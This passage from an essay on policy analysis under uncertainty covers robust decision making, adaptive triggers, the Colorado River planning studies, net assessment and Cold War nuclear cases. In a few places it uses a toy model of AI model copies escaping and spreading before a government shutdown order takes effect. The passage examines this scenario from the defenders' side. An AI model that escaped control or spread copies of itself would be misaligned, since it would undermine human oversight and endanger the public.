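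The search also helps with the revision. Cutting the paperwork from ten hours to two prevents one of the seven failures, halving the time officials take to notice a problem prevents two, and doing both prevents four. In this toy model, drafters who work only on a faster order miss the larger gain from noticing problems sooner.

After analysts conclude that one policy usually does better than another, they keep looking for plausible futures in which it does not. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of comparing carbon taxes alone with carbon taxes plus subsidies for clean technology. The researchers used a model with 30 uncertain inputs to generate 1,611 futures that matched the economic record from 1950 to 2000 but differed by up to a factor of ten in emissions by the middle of this century. Taxes and subsidies together usually did better than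 taxes alone, except where new technology spread easily or climate damage was small. The researchers then used a search algorithm to vary the inputs they had not yet examined, looking for a plausible future that would overturn this conclusion, and found none.

Once the search has reduced dozens of uncertainties to two or three that affect the choice, the parties can ask how likely those conditions would have to be for a different policy to be the better choice, as the legislators did with *p*. Lempert and colleagues also recommend trying several sets of probabilities to see whether the conclusion stays the same.

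### Adaptive pathways and triggers

Often no fixed policy does well enough in every scenario, so planners look for one that changes as evidence comes in. An adaptive pathway is a planned sequence of actions, with conditions for moving from one to the next. Planners work out when each action would stop being enough, which others would still be available by then, and how long those would take to prepare. They may also include shaping actions, which make a bad future less likely, and hedging actions, which limit the harm if it happens anyway.

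Each move along the pathway needs a signpost, which is something to monitor, and a trigger, which is the value of the signpost that prompts the move. The search for failures can suggest signposts because it identifies the conditions that separate success from failure. For example, the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California ran its planning model on many thousands of combinations of demand, climate and other conditions. According to *Developing Key Indicators for Adaptive Water Planning*, it used the results to help decide when to revisit a 25-year plan.

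Bayes's rule gives one way to decide how strong the evidence for a trigger should be. The odds of rapid progress after a signal equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times likelier the signal is under rapid progress than otherwise. In the payoff table *p* was 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. Monitoring becomes better than waiting at 0.25, or 1 to 3, so the government should move to monitoring on a signal that is three times likelier under rapid progress. Strict rules become best at odds of 10 to 9, which would take a signal ten times likelier. (This assumes that the signal is equally likely under slow and steady progress.)

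People who start with different estimates may still disagree after the same signal. Someone who puts *p* at 0.02 needs a signal about 16 times more likely under rapid progress before she prefers monitoring. A signal 20 times more likely would raise her estimate to 0.29, so she would prefer monitoring, but it would raise her colleague's from 0.1 to 0.69, so he would prefer strict rules. The parties therefore have to agree in advance on both the signpost and what they will do when it reaches the trigger.

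A trigger also has to leave time to act. If a dangerous capability doubles every four months and the response takes a year to prepare, the capability will double three times before the response is ready, so the trigger has to be set at an eighth of the level the government fears. But an earlier trigger will cause more false alarms. The House bill's trigger is late, so it should at least produce few of them.

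AI developers and foreign governments may have reasons to conceal their progress, which could make it harder to monitor than a river's water level. A signpost may then become visible only when it is already time to act, so planners would have to prepare earlier and at greater expense. Policymakers may also fail to follow the plan. The carbon tax in the climate study rose on a schedule and fell back to its starting level in a recession, but the researchers didn't examine how one legislature could make a later one keep to those rules.

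### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people and more than 4.5 million acres of farmland in seven American states, and Mexico also depends on it. A 1922 compact divides 15 million acre-feet of water a year between the upper and lower states, and a 1944 treaty gives Mexico another 1.5 million. (An acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot, and is about 1,230 cubic metres.) In 2010 the states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river with them, began studying whether the river could keep meeting these commitments. They used robust decision making to look for weaknesses and remedies.

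The study team took streamflows from historical records, evidence of ancient climates, and climate models. They combined these with six projections of demand and two sets of operating assumptions to get 23,508 futures. A model of the river and its 12 reservoirs simulated each future month by month from 2012 to 2060. One main target was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, above an elevation of 1,000 feet.

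The search found that the lower states' supply was vulnerable if the long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and included an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million. Water managers can compare those figures with their gauge readings, which they couldn't do with only a probability of shortage.

The parties then assembled four portfolios of remedies, such as desalination, wastewater reuse and conservation. In the simulations, a manager checked the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell and the flow over the previous five years, and started the next project on the list whenever these fell below set values. In futures where supply declined, the two portfolios that protected Lake Mead best cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. Another portfolio, with more environmental measures, protected it less well but cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion a year.

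In a 2015 RAND follow-up, Bloom varied the triggers. When the simulated manager acted sooner, the river missed its targets in fewer futures, but the range of possible costs grew. Of the two fixed alternatives, carrying on as before left too little water in dry futures, and building everything at once was wasteful in wet ones.

Bloom also drew up a pathway in which managers would add 2.1 million acre-feet a year of new supply or savings by 2030 if the river stayed on a course of low flows and severe drought. If the evidence by then pointed to a severe decline, they would need more than 3.6 million in the following decade. But recognising a severe decline could take a long time. A simulated planner who gave it a 25 per cent chance in 2012, and updated by Bayes's rule as flows fell, was still not certain of it by 2040. Bloom found that if the chance of a severe decline was about 30 per cent,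 the projects on the list would probably not be enough, and the region would need more drastic changes such as new pricing or water markets.

The federal government has since used similar methods to compare rules for operating the reservoirs after 2026. In *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), part of a draft environmental statement from January, the Bureau of Reclamation judges each alternative by the range of streamflows it can handle and the conditions in which it is likely to fail. The Bureau argues against relying on assumed probabilities, partly because the region would be left with needlessly expensive or austere measures if conditions turned out better than assumed. For the final statement, published in July, modellers simulated each alternative with 400 streamflow sequences, according to RiverWare (2026), whose software they used.

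The Bureau's return to the method suggests that its planners find it useful. But most of the evidence that the revised plans work still comes from the same kind of model that the planners used to design them. Nobody can rerun the years since 2012 under a conventional plan to see whether the river would have been worse off.

### Judgements inside the model

Robust decision making is open to the same objection as scenarios without probabilities. Someone still has to choose which futures to include, and that choice affects which policy looks robust. *A new lens on the Colorado River* (Maven's Notebook, 2025) reports that the Bureau pooled streamflows from four methods because none was clearly the best. Pooling is a reasonable response, but the mix of streamflows still determines how many dry futures each alternative is tested against.

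The toy model of the shutdown order shows how counting futures can mislead. The order arrived in time in nine of 16 futures, or 56 per cent. If an analyst adds a fifth possibility, that copies take 192 hours to spread beyond reach, the order also works in all four of the new futures and the share rises to 13 of 20, or 65 per cent. The share rises even though the policy is the same and nobody has learned anything about how models spread. Counting futures in effect treats them as equally likely, and readers may mistake the share for a measure of safety.

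Lempert and colleagues accept that people have to make such judgements, but argue that their method makes the judgements explicit. They advise analysts to include doubtful futures at first, because the parties can examine an implausible future and remove it if it turns out to matter, but can't examine one that was left out. Anyone who distrusts a conclusion can propose another future and have the computer run it. By the end, the parties should know which futures and values they are treating as unimportant when they choose a policy.

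This is a good reply to complaints about the range of inputs, provided that critics have access to the model and analysts publish the conditions of failure as well as the percentages. It is weaker when the model's structure is at fault. Searching the toy model would never turn up a future in which officials reach every server in time but don't know how to stop what is running there, because the model doesn't include that possibility. Analysts can build several models with different structures, but only structures that someone has thought of.

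### How far this has gone in AI policy

No one appears to have published a full robust decision making study of an AI policy, though advocates have proposed such studies in online forums for several years. One proposal is to simulate how developers, users and regulators respond to one another, and another, from 2026, is to give think tanks an open model they could adapt to their own plans. General-purpose software for running and searching such simulations already exists.

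AI researchers have large sets of possible futures, such as those from the Centre for Future Generations and from Kilian and colleagues. But neither set came with a model that could calculate how a given law would perform in each future.

Hydrologists know that water entering a reservoir must stay there, flow out, evaporate or seep away, and they have decades of measurements to test a river model against. Modellers of AI policy have nothing comparable for how a licensing law changes the behaviour of AI companies, or how Beijing would respond to an American shutdown power. They would have to guess at these relationships, and with enough freedom to do so, they could make almost any policy look robust or fragile.

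Narrower questions are more promising. A model of the hours between an escape and a shutdown order would need only a few relationships. Cloud companies already know some of these, such as how quickly a customer can rent more servers. Exercises could supply rough figures for how long officials take to consult one another and sign an order.

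## How a net assessment is made

Net assessors study how a rival government has behaved, what it spends money on, and who inside it makes the decisions. Planners can do this even when they can't model how that government will respond to a policy. Net assessors rely more on history, economics and the study of organisations than on computer models.

Practitioners define net assessment slightly differently. Skypek (2010), in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, quotes two who worked in the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. Eliot Cohen called the method "the appraisal of military balances", and Stephen Rosen called it "the analysis of the interaction of national security establishments in peacetime and war". Rosen's definition focuses on the organisations that build and use the weapons, and it includes peacetime, when most of the competition takes place. The official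 definition, in the Department of Defense's *Director of Net Assessment* (2009), is broader. It covers the military, technological, political, economic and other factors behind nations' relative military capability, and gives the purpose as finding problems and opportunities that deserve senior officials' attention.

### Marshall's 1972 framework

Andrew Marshall set out the reasoning in *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets*, a report for the US Air Force dated April 1972, before he ran the office. The summary is also available in German as RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972). Marshall believed that the strategic arms competition would continue whatever the arms control talks of the time produced, but that the United States could influence its character, partly through treaties and more through the way it competed.

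American planners were used to a large lead, but by 1972, Marshall wrote, the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in the size of its strategic forces and spending on them, and was closing the gap in military research. The United States could no longer afford to lead in every technology it considered important, so it would have to decide where to stay ahead and where to let the Soviets lead. To do that, it needed to know what each side was comparatively good at.

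Marshall also worried that planners who bought an expensive defence against every possible Soviet development, however unlikely, would have too little left for the likelier ones. Maximin leads to the same problem. Marshall recommended Bayesian methods because they weigh risks by their probability and lead to prudent choices instead of excessively cautious ones. Net assessment, at least as its founder described it, therefore used probabilities.

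Marshall considered the usual account of the arms race either demonstrably wrong or very doubtful. In that account, each side's forces closely followed the other's, so restraint by one would bring restraint by the other. He said the better of the classified studies showed the two sides' forces interacting slowly and in complicated ways, because those forces resulted from bargaining among organisations with conflicting aims. He still thought the United States could probably make the Soviets spend more in certain areas, which would leave them less for weapons that threatened the United States more.

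The Soviets could also impose costs on the United States. If they built missiles that could destroy hardened targets, such as underground launch silos, the United States might have to pay for elaborate protection or scrap the threatened weapons. If the United States chose not to build such missiles, the Soviets would avoid similar costs.

Marshall meant the framework to persuade as well as to guide research. He wanted historians of the competition to check his assumptions and a wider public to believe that the competition was inevitable. He promised the Air Force, among other benefits, help in answering critics who opposed its programmes mainly for the sake of arms-race stability.

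### The usual steps

No textbook sets out the steps, but Skypek's outline and Bracken's (2006) description in *Net Assessment* overlap enough to suggest a usual order.

The analyst first decides which competition matters. It may be defined by region, such as Central Europe, or by type of force, such as navies. Bracken gives General Motors as a cautionary example. In the 1970s it watched Ford and Chrysler, which used the same technology and recruited from the same labour markets, but overlooked Toyota and Nissan, which managed inventory and production quite differently. Marshall suggested asking whether the country has a problem, how big it is, whether it is growing, and what causes it.

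The analyst next follows trends over decades, because changes that look small from year to year can add up. Bracken wrote in 2006 that China had more than 800 missiles facing Taiwan, up from almost none 20 years earlier. Someone who asked only whether Beijing was about to attack would have missed this buildup. The Pentagon's directive requires the director to maintain a library of old intelligence and of data on American forces so that analysts can make such comparisons.

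The analyst then looks for asymmetries. In one of Skypek's examples, a country called Green has modern aircraft with precision weapons, while its neighbour Orange has the stronger army and navy. The two would prepare for different wars, and a single total for each side's strength would hide the difference.

Working out how the rival measures the balance is probably the hardest step. Analysts tend to assume that the other side reasons as they do, an error called mirror-imaging. Marshall warned that Soviet planners probably had different wars in mind and judged their forces by different measures. A rival may also have no single plan. According to Bracken, the Soviet Union never matched its weapons efficiently to American weaknesses, because design bureaus with political influence or famous engineers received more than their share of the money. Looking for a careful strategy behind every new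 Soviet weapon would therefore have misled American analysts about both the weapons and the strategy.

The analyst tests the resulting picture in a few scenarios, which may look 20 or 25 years ahead. Many are played as wargames, in which a Red team plays the rival, a Blue team plays the analyst's own side, and a Control team referees. In 1972 Marshall proposed games in which the players would decide what forces each side should build. A turn might cover a year's budget in such a game, or an hour in an exercise about an emergency shutdown.

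Finally, the analyst lists the main uncertainties, such as what allies or other countries would do, and states the problems and opportunities. Marshall wanted assessors to offer "diagnosis of problems and opportunities, rather than recommended actions". Bracken also leaves the choice of strategy to policymakers, but thinks an assessor can say what any good strategy would need to include.

### Weapons counts and intelligence estimates

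Net assessors count each side's weapons, but they use the totals as one piece of evidence among several. Marshall's example of why totals are not enough was the German attack of 1940, which quickly defeated French and British forces of about equal strength. Skypek attributes the result to new German ways of fighting. But he adds that the larger side has won most wars, and that the Allies had fewer forces in the sector where the Germans broke through. A count by sector would therefore have revealed part of the danger.

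Intelligence estimates usually describe only the foreign side. A net assessor also has to examine American forces, programmes and policies, and be as frank about their weaknesses as about the rival's. Bracken gives an example of what can go wrong when the relevant information is split between different people. In the 1950s, RAND analysts studied the threat from Soviet nuclear bombers. A few intelligence officials knew that the bombers' engines were so unreliable that many would fail over the Arctic, but secrecy rules prevented them from telling RAND. The analysts therefore overestimated the threat, and Pentagon officials who read their reports had no reason to suspect the omission.

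Bracken compares the "net" in net assessment to net profit, which is a company's revenue minus its costs. The comparison is limited because American bombers and Soviet interceptors, unlike revenue and costs, have no common unit. The assessor has to judge how they would affect each other.

### Bombers and Soviet air defence

Marshall's best-known argument about long-term competition is that the United States should keep its bombers partly because the Soviet Union would then keep paying for air defence and have less money for more dangerous weapons. The argument applies the advice in his 1972 report to steer the competition into areas where the Soviets are at a disadvantage, though the report's summary does not mention bombers.

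The relevant competition is the long contest in strategic nuclear forces. A net assessor would compare the cost of delivering warheads by bomber and by missile, as a narrower study might, but would also ask what each weapon leads the other side to buy.

Marshall and Joseph Loftus, a colleague at RAND, looked for the answer in long-term trends in Soviet military spending. They concluded that the Soviets were predisposed to invest heavily in territorial air defence, the radars, fighters and missiles that protect a country from air attack, partly because of the trauma of the German invasion (National Institute for Public Policy, 2024). There was also an organisational asymmetry, since the Soviet Union had a separate and very powerful air defence service and the United States did not. Geography created another asymmetry, because bomber crews could choose where to cross the very long Soviet border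 and the Soviets had to watch all of it.

These facts suggest that Soviet leaders would judge air defence differently from the way an American economist might. By the 1970s American missiles could destroy Soviet cities whether or not the bombers got through, so a planner who cared only about limiting the damage might have stopped paying for defences against bombers. The service that existed to shoot down aircraft would have argued against that, and it had the influence to be heard. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) argues more generally that American models of rational choice could not reliably forecast what the Soviets would do.

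The amount of money involved is much less certain. In his summary, Marshall gave no estimate of Soviet spending on air defence and acknowledged that comparing the two countries' military spending was very difficult. Analysts could work out what a Soviet radar would have cost to build in America, but they could not easily work out what the Soviet economy gave up to build it. They would also have needed to know what the Soviets would have spent if the Americans had scrapped their bombers, which nobody could observe.

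A simple formula shows why this last figure matters. Let *B* be the yearly cost of keeping the bombers and *V* their yearly value as a deterrent, apart from any effect on Soviet spending. Let *D*₁ be what the Soviets spend on air defence if the bombers stay, and *D*₀ what they spend if the bombers go. Finally, let *w* be the benefit to the United States, in dollars, of each extra dollar that the Soviets put into air defence. Keeping the bombers is worthwhile if

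*V* + *w* × (*D*₁ − *D*₀) > *B*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the bombers cost the United States $5 billion a year and are worth $3 billion as a deterrent, and that the Soviets would spend $12 billion on air defence with them and $9 billion without. The bombers account for $3 billion of the Soviet spending, not the full $12 billion. If each of those extra Soviet dollars is worth *w* dollars to the United States, the bombers are worth keeping when 3 + 3*w* is greater than 5, which means *w* must be greater than two-thirds.

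If the Soviets are so attached to air defence that they would spend $11 billion even without the bombers, the difference falls to $1 billion, and *w* would have to be greater than 2. The Soviet predisposition that Marshall and Loftus identified therefore has opposite effects on the argument, because it makes the Soviets likely to keep spending whether the bombers stay or go.

The value of *w* depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. If it would have paid for accurate missiles, the United States might gain a good deal from each dollar diverted. If it would have paid for housing, the gain in security would be small, at least until economic strain began to affect the Soviet armed forces. If Moscow raised the defence budget to cover air defence, the missile programme would lose nothing.

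Marshall thought the two sides reacted slowly, which affects when keeping the bombers would divert Soviet money. If the air defence service could protect its budget for ten years after the last American bomber retired, keeping the bombers would divert very little extra money during those years. The benefit would come later, when the service's budget would otherwise have begun to shrink.

An assessor could test the argument in three scenarios. In the first, the Soviets keep building defences that the bombers can still get through, and the argument holds. In the second, the defences improve until few bombers would survive, so *V* falls and the Soviets have spent their money well. In the third, a new leader overrules the air defence service and moves its budget to missiles while the bombers are still in service. The Americans then divert almost no Soviet spending and face more missiles. To judge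 which scenario was most likely, the assessor would need to know how politically secure the air defence service was and how well its weapons worked.

At the end of such a study, a careful assessor would report that the Soviets seem unusually willing to pay for defences against bombers, which is an opportunity, but that the United States might spend more on encouraging them than it gains. The Secretary of Defense would then decide what to do about the bombers, but leaving out a recommendation does not make the assessment fully neutral. Marshall wrote his 1972 report for the Air Force, which owned the bombers, and officers there could easily see what the opportunity implied without being told.

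### Objections to the method

Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained in 1973 that net assessment was ill-defined. Decades later, Skypek found that people still learned it more by apprenticeship than from books. Practitioners have also disagreed about its theory. Shishko (1979), in *Long-term military competition, past, present, and future*, described two schools, one borrowing from business planning and the other from economics. Without an agreed procedure, two analysts can study the same rivalry and reach opposite conclusions, and a reader may be unable to tell where one of them went wrong.

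Bracken replies that net assessment is a practice, like running a business, and that people can improve at the skills it requires. Formal techniques need a well-defined problem, and most problems a net assessor faces are not well defined at first. He wants analysts to "model simple and think complex", that is, to use a few plain numbers and think hard about what they mean. His argument is a good reason not to reduce the method to a formula, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon couldn't give the same files to two separate teams and compare their diagnoses.

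Secrecy makes such checks harder. Many of the assessments remain classified, and The Strategy Bridge's *The Department of Defense Needs to Relearn the (Almost) Lost Art* (2020) says that the method has largely fallen into disuse as a public guide to defence planning. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because an honest list of a country's weaknesses is useful to its enemies. Cohen observed that even inside the Pentagon, the armed services are sometimes reluctant to show a civilian office evidence of their failings.

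Defenders respond that much of the useful information is public. Bracken compares net assessors to Wall Street investors, some of whom make far more money than others from the same company accounts. But his own story about the Soviet bomber engines shows how one secret fact can ruin an otherwise careful study. Outsiders can also look up how an investor's choices turned out, which they can't do with a classified assessment.

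The method has also depended on very few people, above all Marshall, who ran the office for more than 40 years. His staff learned the craft from him, so they might well have repeated any mistake he made about the Soviet Union. Cohen's defence of civilian leadership partly justifies this reliance, because military officers change jobs every two or three years, too often to follow a trend over decades, and tend to avoid political questions. His argument supports having permanent staff, but not keeping one director for several decades. More independent offices would help, and there are signs of interest abroad. According to The Forge's *Net Assessment*, Australia's 2023 Defence Strategic Review recommended the approach for the country's defence planning.

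The last objection is that nobody can score the results. A diagnosis of Soviet weakness has no date by which it must come true, and an office that recommends nothing can't be blamed for a policy that fails. Barry Watts, who worked for Marshall, described his influence as "hard to nail down". Looking back in 2000, Marshall counted a better way of thinking about military balances among the office's biggest contributions.

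Skypek compares the assessor to a doctor, who has more treatments available if the diagnosis comes early. Unlike assessors, however, doctors usually find out whether they were right. Bracken credits net assessors with recognising in the 1980s that Asia would become an important area of military competition. As with scenario writers, the credit they deserve depends on how many of their other expectations proved wrong.

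Assessors could make parts of their work easier to score. The bomber study, for example, could have given one probability that Soviet spending on air defence would stay above a certain level for ten years, and another that the air defence service would keep its independence. Marshall's framework allowed for this, since in 1972 he asked for Bayesian methods and continual checks on how the United States was doing against the Soviet Union.

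## What the nuclear record shows

Historians can later ask whether an analysis was right about the rival and whether it changed what the government did, even if the assessor gave no probabilities. Nuclear planning offers the longest record on both questions. American officials paid for a great deal of analysis, part of which archivists have since released. Of five well-known cases, only the dispute over Soviet military spending was net assessment in Marshall's sense. The others were a study of where to base American bombers, a series of intelligence estimates, an exercise, and a standard for guarding nuclear plants.

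### Where to base the bombers

In the early 1950s the US Air Force relied heavily on medium-range bombers, which could not fly from American soil to the Soviet Union and back without refuelling, so it was building overseas bases to bring them closer. The Air Staff asked RAND about this force, and RAND's researchers began work in the summer of 1951. According to RAND's own chronology, the researchers sped up their work in 1952 at the request of General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force's chief of staff, and finished the first phase in 1953.

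In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (1954), Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues compared bases by four distances: to the targets, to good entry points into Soviet air defences, to the base's source of supplies, and to the places from which the Soviets could attack it. They then worked out how these distances together affected costs and losses. A base near the Soviet Union saved fuel, but Soviet bombers could easily reach it and destroy the aircraft on the ground.

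The number of bombers that reach their targets is *N* × *g* × *f*, where *N* is the number the budget pays for, *g* is the share that survives an attack on the base, and *f* is the share of survivors that gets through the defences. In an invented example, the same money pays for 100 bombers at forward bases or 60 at home, because those at home need expensive refuelling on the longer flight. A surprise attack leaves 20 per cent of the forward bombers and 80 per cent of those at home, and 70 per cent of the survivors get through in either case. About 34 bombers reach their targets from home, compared with 14 from forward bases. Losses on the ground can therefore outweigh the savings from a shorter flight.

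Wohlstetter and his co-authors recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using overseas bases mainly as refuelling stops. Air Force leaders accepted much of this in late 1953. The study seems to deserve some credit, because the Air Force had asked the question, its chief of staff wanted the answer sooner, and RAND's researchers briefed the Air Staff and several commands before the decision.

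But the Air Force had other reasons to bring its bombers home. Its crews were getting better at refuelling in the air, and the B-52, which entered service in 1955, had the range to operate from American bases. The study probably drew attention to losses on the ground and hastened the change, though nobody can say by how much.

The same year, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defences they had recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against a ballistic missile that arrived with essentially no warning. They thought the Soviets might have such a missile by the end of the decade.

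### The missile gap

In August 1957 TASS, the Soviet news agency, announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile. The CIA had drafted the first national estimate of Soviet guided missiles in 1954, but according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), the fear that the Soviets had pulled ahead began in 1957. In August 1958 American analysts judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 of these missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962.

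By August 1960 U.S. intelligence agencies disagreed openly about how many missiles the Soviets would have on launchers in mid-1961. The CIA expected about 150, the Air Force 200, and the Army and Navy 50. The Air Force was asking Congress for missiles of its own, and the Army and Navy were competing with it for the same money.

All three estimates were far too high. The Soviets deployed their first intercontinental missile, the SS-6, on only four launchers at one site, according to a 1963 American estimate published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. Even the Army and Navy's estimate was too high by a factor of about 12.

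The analysts had good evidence that the missile existed but almost none about how many the Soviets were deploying, so they reasoned from what Soviet factories could produce. The 1958 figure of 500 described what the Soviets could do. In AI planning terms, it was closer to a scenario than a forecast, but politicians and journalists treated it as a prediction. The SS-6 was slow to fuel and expensive to base, and the Soviets chose to wait for a better missile.

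Satellite photographs settled whether there was a missile gap. According to Military Wiki, a volunteer-written encyclopedia, the new Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, personally examined the pictures in January 1961. Gilpatric had firmly believed in the gap, but they found no launchers. By that summer, analysts had good coverage of more than half the areas where deployment was most likely, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*. Many suspected areas had no missile complexes, but two of the five confirmed or possible complexes were in places the analysts had not suspected.

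In September 1961, American analysts estimated that the Soviet force had no more than 25 missiles. They considered this estimate on "firmer ground than any previous estimate" (Office of the Historian, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61*, 1961). The Soviets later built a larger force, and by October 1963 the Americans counted between 105 and 120 operational launchers.

John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and in his first months as president he sped up the Polaris and Minuteman missile programmes. Bad estimates may not have caused this build-up. A CIA official who drafted the agency's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) accepted that the estimates contributed to the political crisis but denied that they caused it. He blamed the surge in Soviet missile development and space flight that began in the summer of 1957, which impressed estimators, policymakers, legislators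 and the public.

The agency had an obvious interest in that explanation, but later events partly support it. If the estimates had been the main cause of the build-up, the correction in September 1961 should have slowed it. Instead, the administration kept building and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Politicians and the armed services had wanted more missiles for several reasons, and the programmes already had contractors and supporters in Congress. An inflated comparison may therefore do lasting damage even if analysts correct it within a few years, and the same risk applies to comparisons of national AI programmes.

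### What the Soviet military cost

The United States could watch missile sites from space, but it had no comparable way to observe the Soviet defence budget. Analysts wanted to know what share of Soviet national product went to the military. Soviet leaders could continue the competition for decades if the share was small, but would soon have to choose between weapons, investment and living standards if it was very large. *Comparisons of US and SU Defense Expenditures* (Marshall, 1975) distinguished this "burden" question from the other question people asked when comparing the two countries' spending.

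CIA analysts counted Soviet forces and estimated their cost in roubles. The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* describes a puzzle in the results that analysts called the GNP (gross national product) paradox. The Soviet economy was about half the size of the American one, and Soviet military programmes were at least as large. Military spending should therefore have taken at least twice as large a share of GNP in the Soviet Union as in the United States, but the estimates made the two shares roughly equal. This was partly because comparisons in dollars valued a Soviet conscript at an American soldier's wage, which made Soviet programmes look larger, but the rouble prices were also wrong.

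In 1976 the CIA obtained new information and nearly doubled its estimate of Soviet military spending, from 6–8 per cent of national product to 11–13 per cent. Most of the increase reflected the discovery that Soviet industry used far more resources than analysts had thought to build the weapons they already knew about. The revision therefore left the military threat much as it was and made the Soviet economy look weaker. Someone who read only the spending figure could easily have drawn the opposite conclusion.

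| Who made the estimate | Years it covers | Share of Soviet national product |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, before the revision | Early to mid-1970s | 6–8% |
| CIA, after the revision | 1970–75 | 11–13% |
| Critics of the CIA | 1975 | 14–15% |
| CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency, in 1986 | Early 1980s | 15–17% |
| Robert Gates, a senior CIA official, "instinctively" | Early 1980s | 25–40% |

The revision also changed the estimated trend, which matters more than the level in a long competition. Within about ten years, official analysts described the share as falling, then flat, then rising. According to a press article in the CIA's files, the old figures had shown it falling by about half since the mid-1950s, while the new ones showed it flat or declining slightly between 1970 and 1975. A later assessment, in the Office of the Historian's *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence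 Agency*, put it at an almost constant 11 to 13 per cent from 1967 to 1977, depending on the definition. In 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*, the two agencies agreed that the share had risen from 12–14 per cent in the early 1970s to 15–17 per cent a decade later.

Gates's range is much higher than the others but not absurd. Suppose analysts put the economy at 100 and military spending at 15. If the economy is really 75 because the official statistics are inflated, and civilian budgets hide another 6 of military spending, the share is 21 out of 75, or 28 per cent. Soviet managers did inflate their figures. *Rubles, Dollars, and Power* (2018), an essay in the Texas National Security Review, gives the example of glass manufacturers who met targets set in square metres by making thinner glass, more of which broke. Analysts knew they had to discount the statistics,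 but none could justify a specific amount.

Historians still disagree about whether the CIA's work on the Soviet economy was a success. The essay compares a critical account, by Marshall and his former Pentagon colleague Abram Shulsky, with a more favourable one by the historian Marc Trachtenberg. Both quote Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under President Carter. In 1979 Turner told Congress that low growth could squeeze Soviet resources "to the point where something has to give". In 1991 he wrote that neither he nor his analysts had ever concluded that something had to give. Trachtenberg takes the 1979 testimony as proof that the agency saw the trouble coming. Marshall and Shulsky reply that the agency's numbers did not suggest a crisis. Turner gave no date or probability in 1979, so both sides can cite his testimony to support their view.

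The essay also traces how such analysis reached presidents, and these records make the case that it influenced policy stronger than in the missile gap. In June 1977 a White House adviser wrote that long-term economic problems might for the first time affect Soviet foreign policy. Carter wrote beside the paragraph, "may be most important of all". That August a committee of senior officials concluded that American economic leverage might be much greater in the 1980s. In October 1981 the CIA's director sent President Reagan a paper that repeated the conclusion that the Soviet Union could not sustain its current course. Ten months later Reagan's national security adviser reported that denying Western credit, food and technology would put more pressure on Soviet leaders to move resources away from weapons.

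Reagan restricted exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union in December 1981, but he cited martial law in Poland as the reason. He had also said before his election that the Soviets could not keep up in an arms race. The analysis gave him evidence for a policy he already favoured, which is a smaller contribution than changing his mind.

Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, cited the rapid growth of Soviet spending to justify a larger American budget, and in 1983 he asked for $274 billion. A press clipping in the Reagan Library reports that CIA analysts were by then lowering their estimate of that growth, and that one intelligence specialist considered the implications too political to discuss safely. By 1986 the agencies had agreed that the slowdown in growth began in 1974.

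### Proud Prophet

In 1983 Weinberger secretly took part in Proud Prophet, a wargame about nuclear war with the Soviet Union. Thomas Schelling, the economist who had suggested the game, directed the umpires. It began on 13 June and ran around the clock for 12 days, with several hundred participants from the armed forces, the CIA and the State Department. To hide Weinberger's involvement, Phillip Karber, a defence analyst who had helped create the game, stood in for him. A retired general did the same for John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Blue team followed existing NATO doctrine, and the Red team used Soviet war plans as American experts understood them.

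Much of what the public knows about how the game unfolded comes from War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, by Frank Jones, a former Pentagon official. The Soviet side used a biological weapon against Bonn and later invaded West Germany. When its forces began to break through, Weinberger ordered limited use of nuclear artillery shells. The Soviets replied in kind. Both sides moved to larger weapons and used a hotline to explain their actions, but neither believed the other. The game ended with an all-out nuclear attack and half a billion dead.

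The participants had assumed that a limited nuclear strike would persuade the Soviets to accept a ceasefire, but in the game it did not. Jones takes this as evidence that the Americans misunderstood Soviet doctrine, which the game can't establish because Americans also played the Soviet side. It shows only that one group of American experts expected the Soviets to behave differently from what the war plans were based on. That was useful because it meant the government's own specialists disagreed about the central assumption of its strategy.

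Accounts of what happened next differ. Paul Bracken, the game's chronicler, who later wrote about net assessment, says that Weinberger and Vessey immediately threw out many strategic concepts, including the early use of nuclear weapons and launching missiles on warning of an attack. He also gives a more modest account, in which Weinberger mainly learned that the government was unprepared for a crisis because it did not understand how one would develop. *Proud Prophet*, a copy of the game's Wikipedia article, makes the stronger claim that attention then shifted to conventional forces and to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a missile shield.

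Reagan announced that plan on 23 March 1983, nearly three months before the game began, so the game cannot have inspired it. The evidence on nuclear doctrine is less clear. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* describes a planning document, signed by Weinberger in March 1982, that embraced fighting a long nuclear war. If Proud Prophet changed Weinberger's mind, later versions of that document should differ. NATO, however, kept Blue's doctrine until after the Cold War. Reagan had also said in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, so his public position did not depend on the game either.

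The most believable claim is that the game affected the people who played it. Weinberger saw his own orders lead to a catastrophe, and he may well have become more cautious as a result. The Pentagon has released the official report, but without its findings and their "real world implications", which could confirm this.

### The design basis threat

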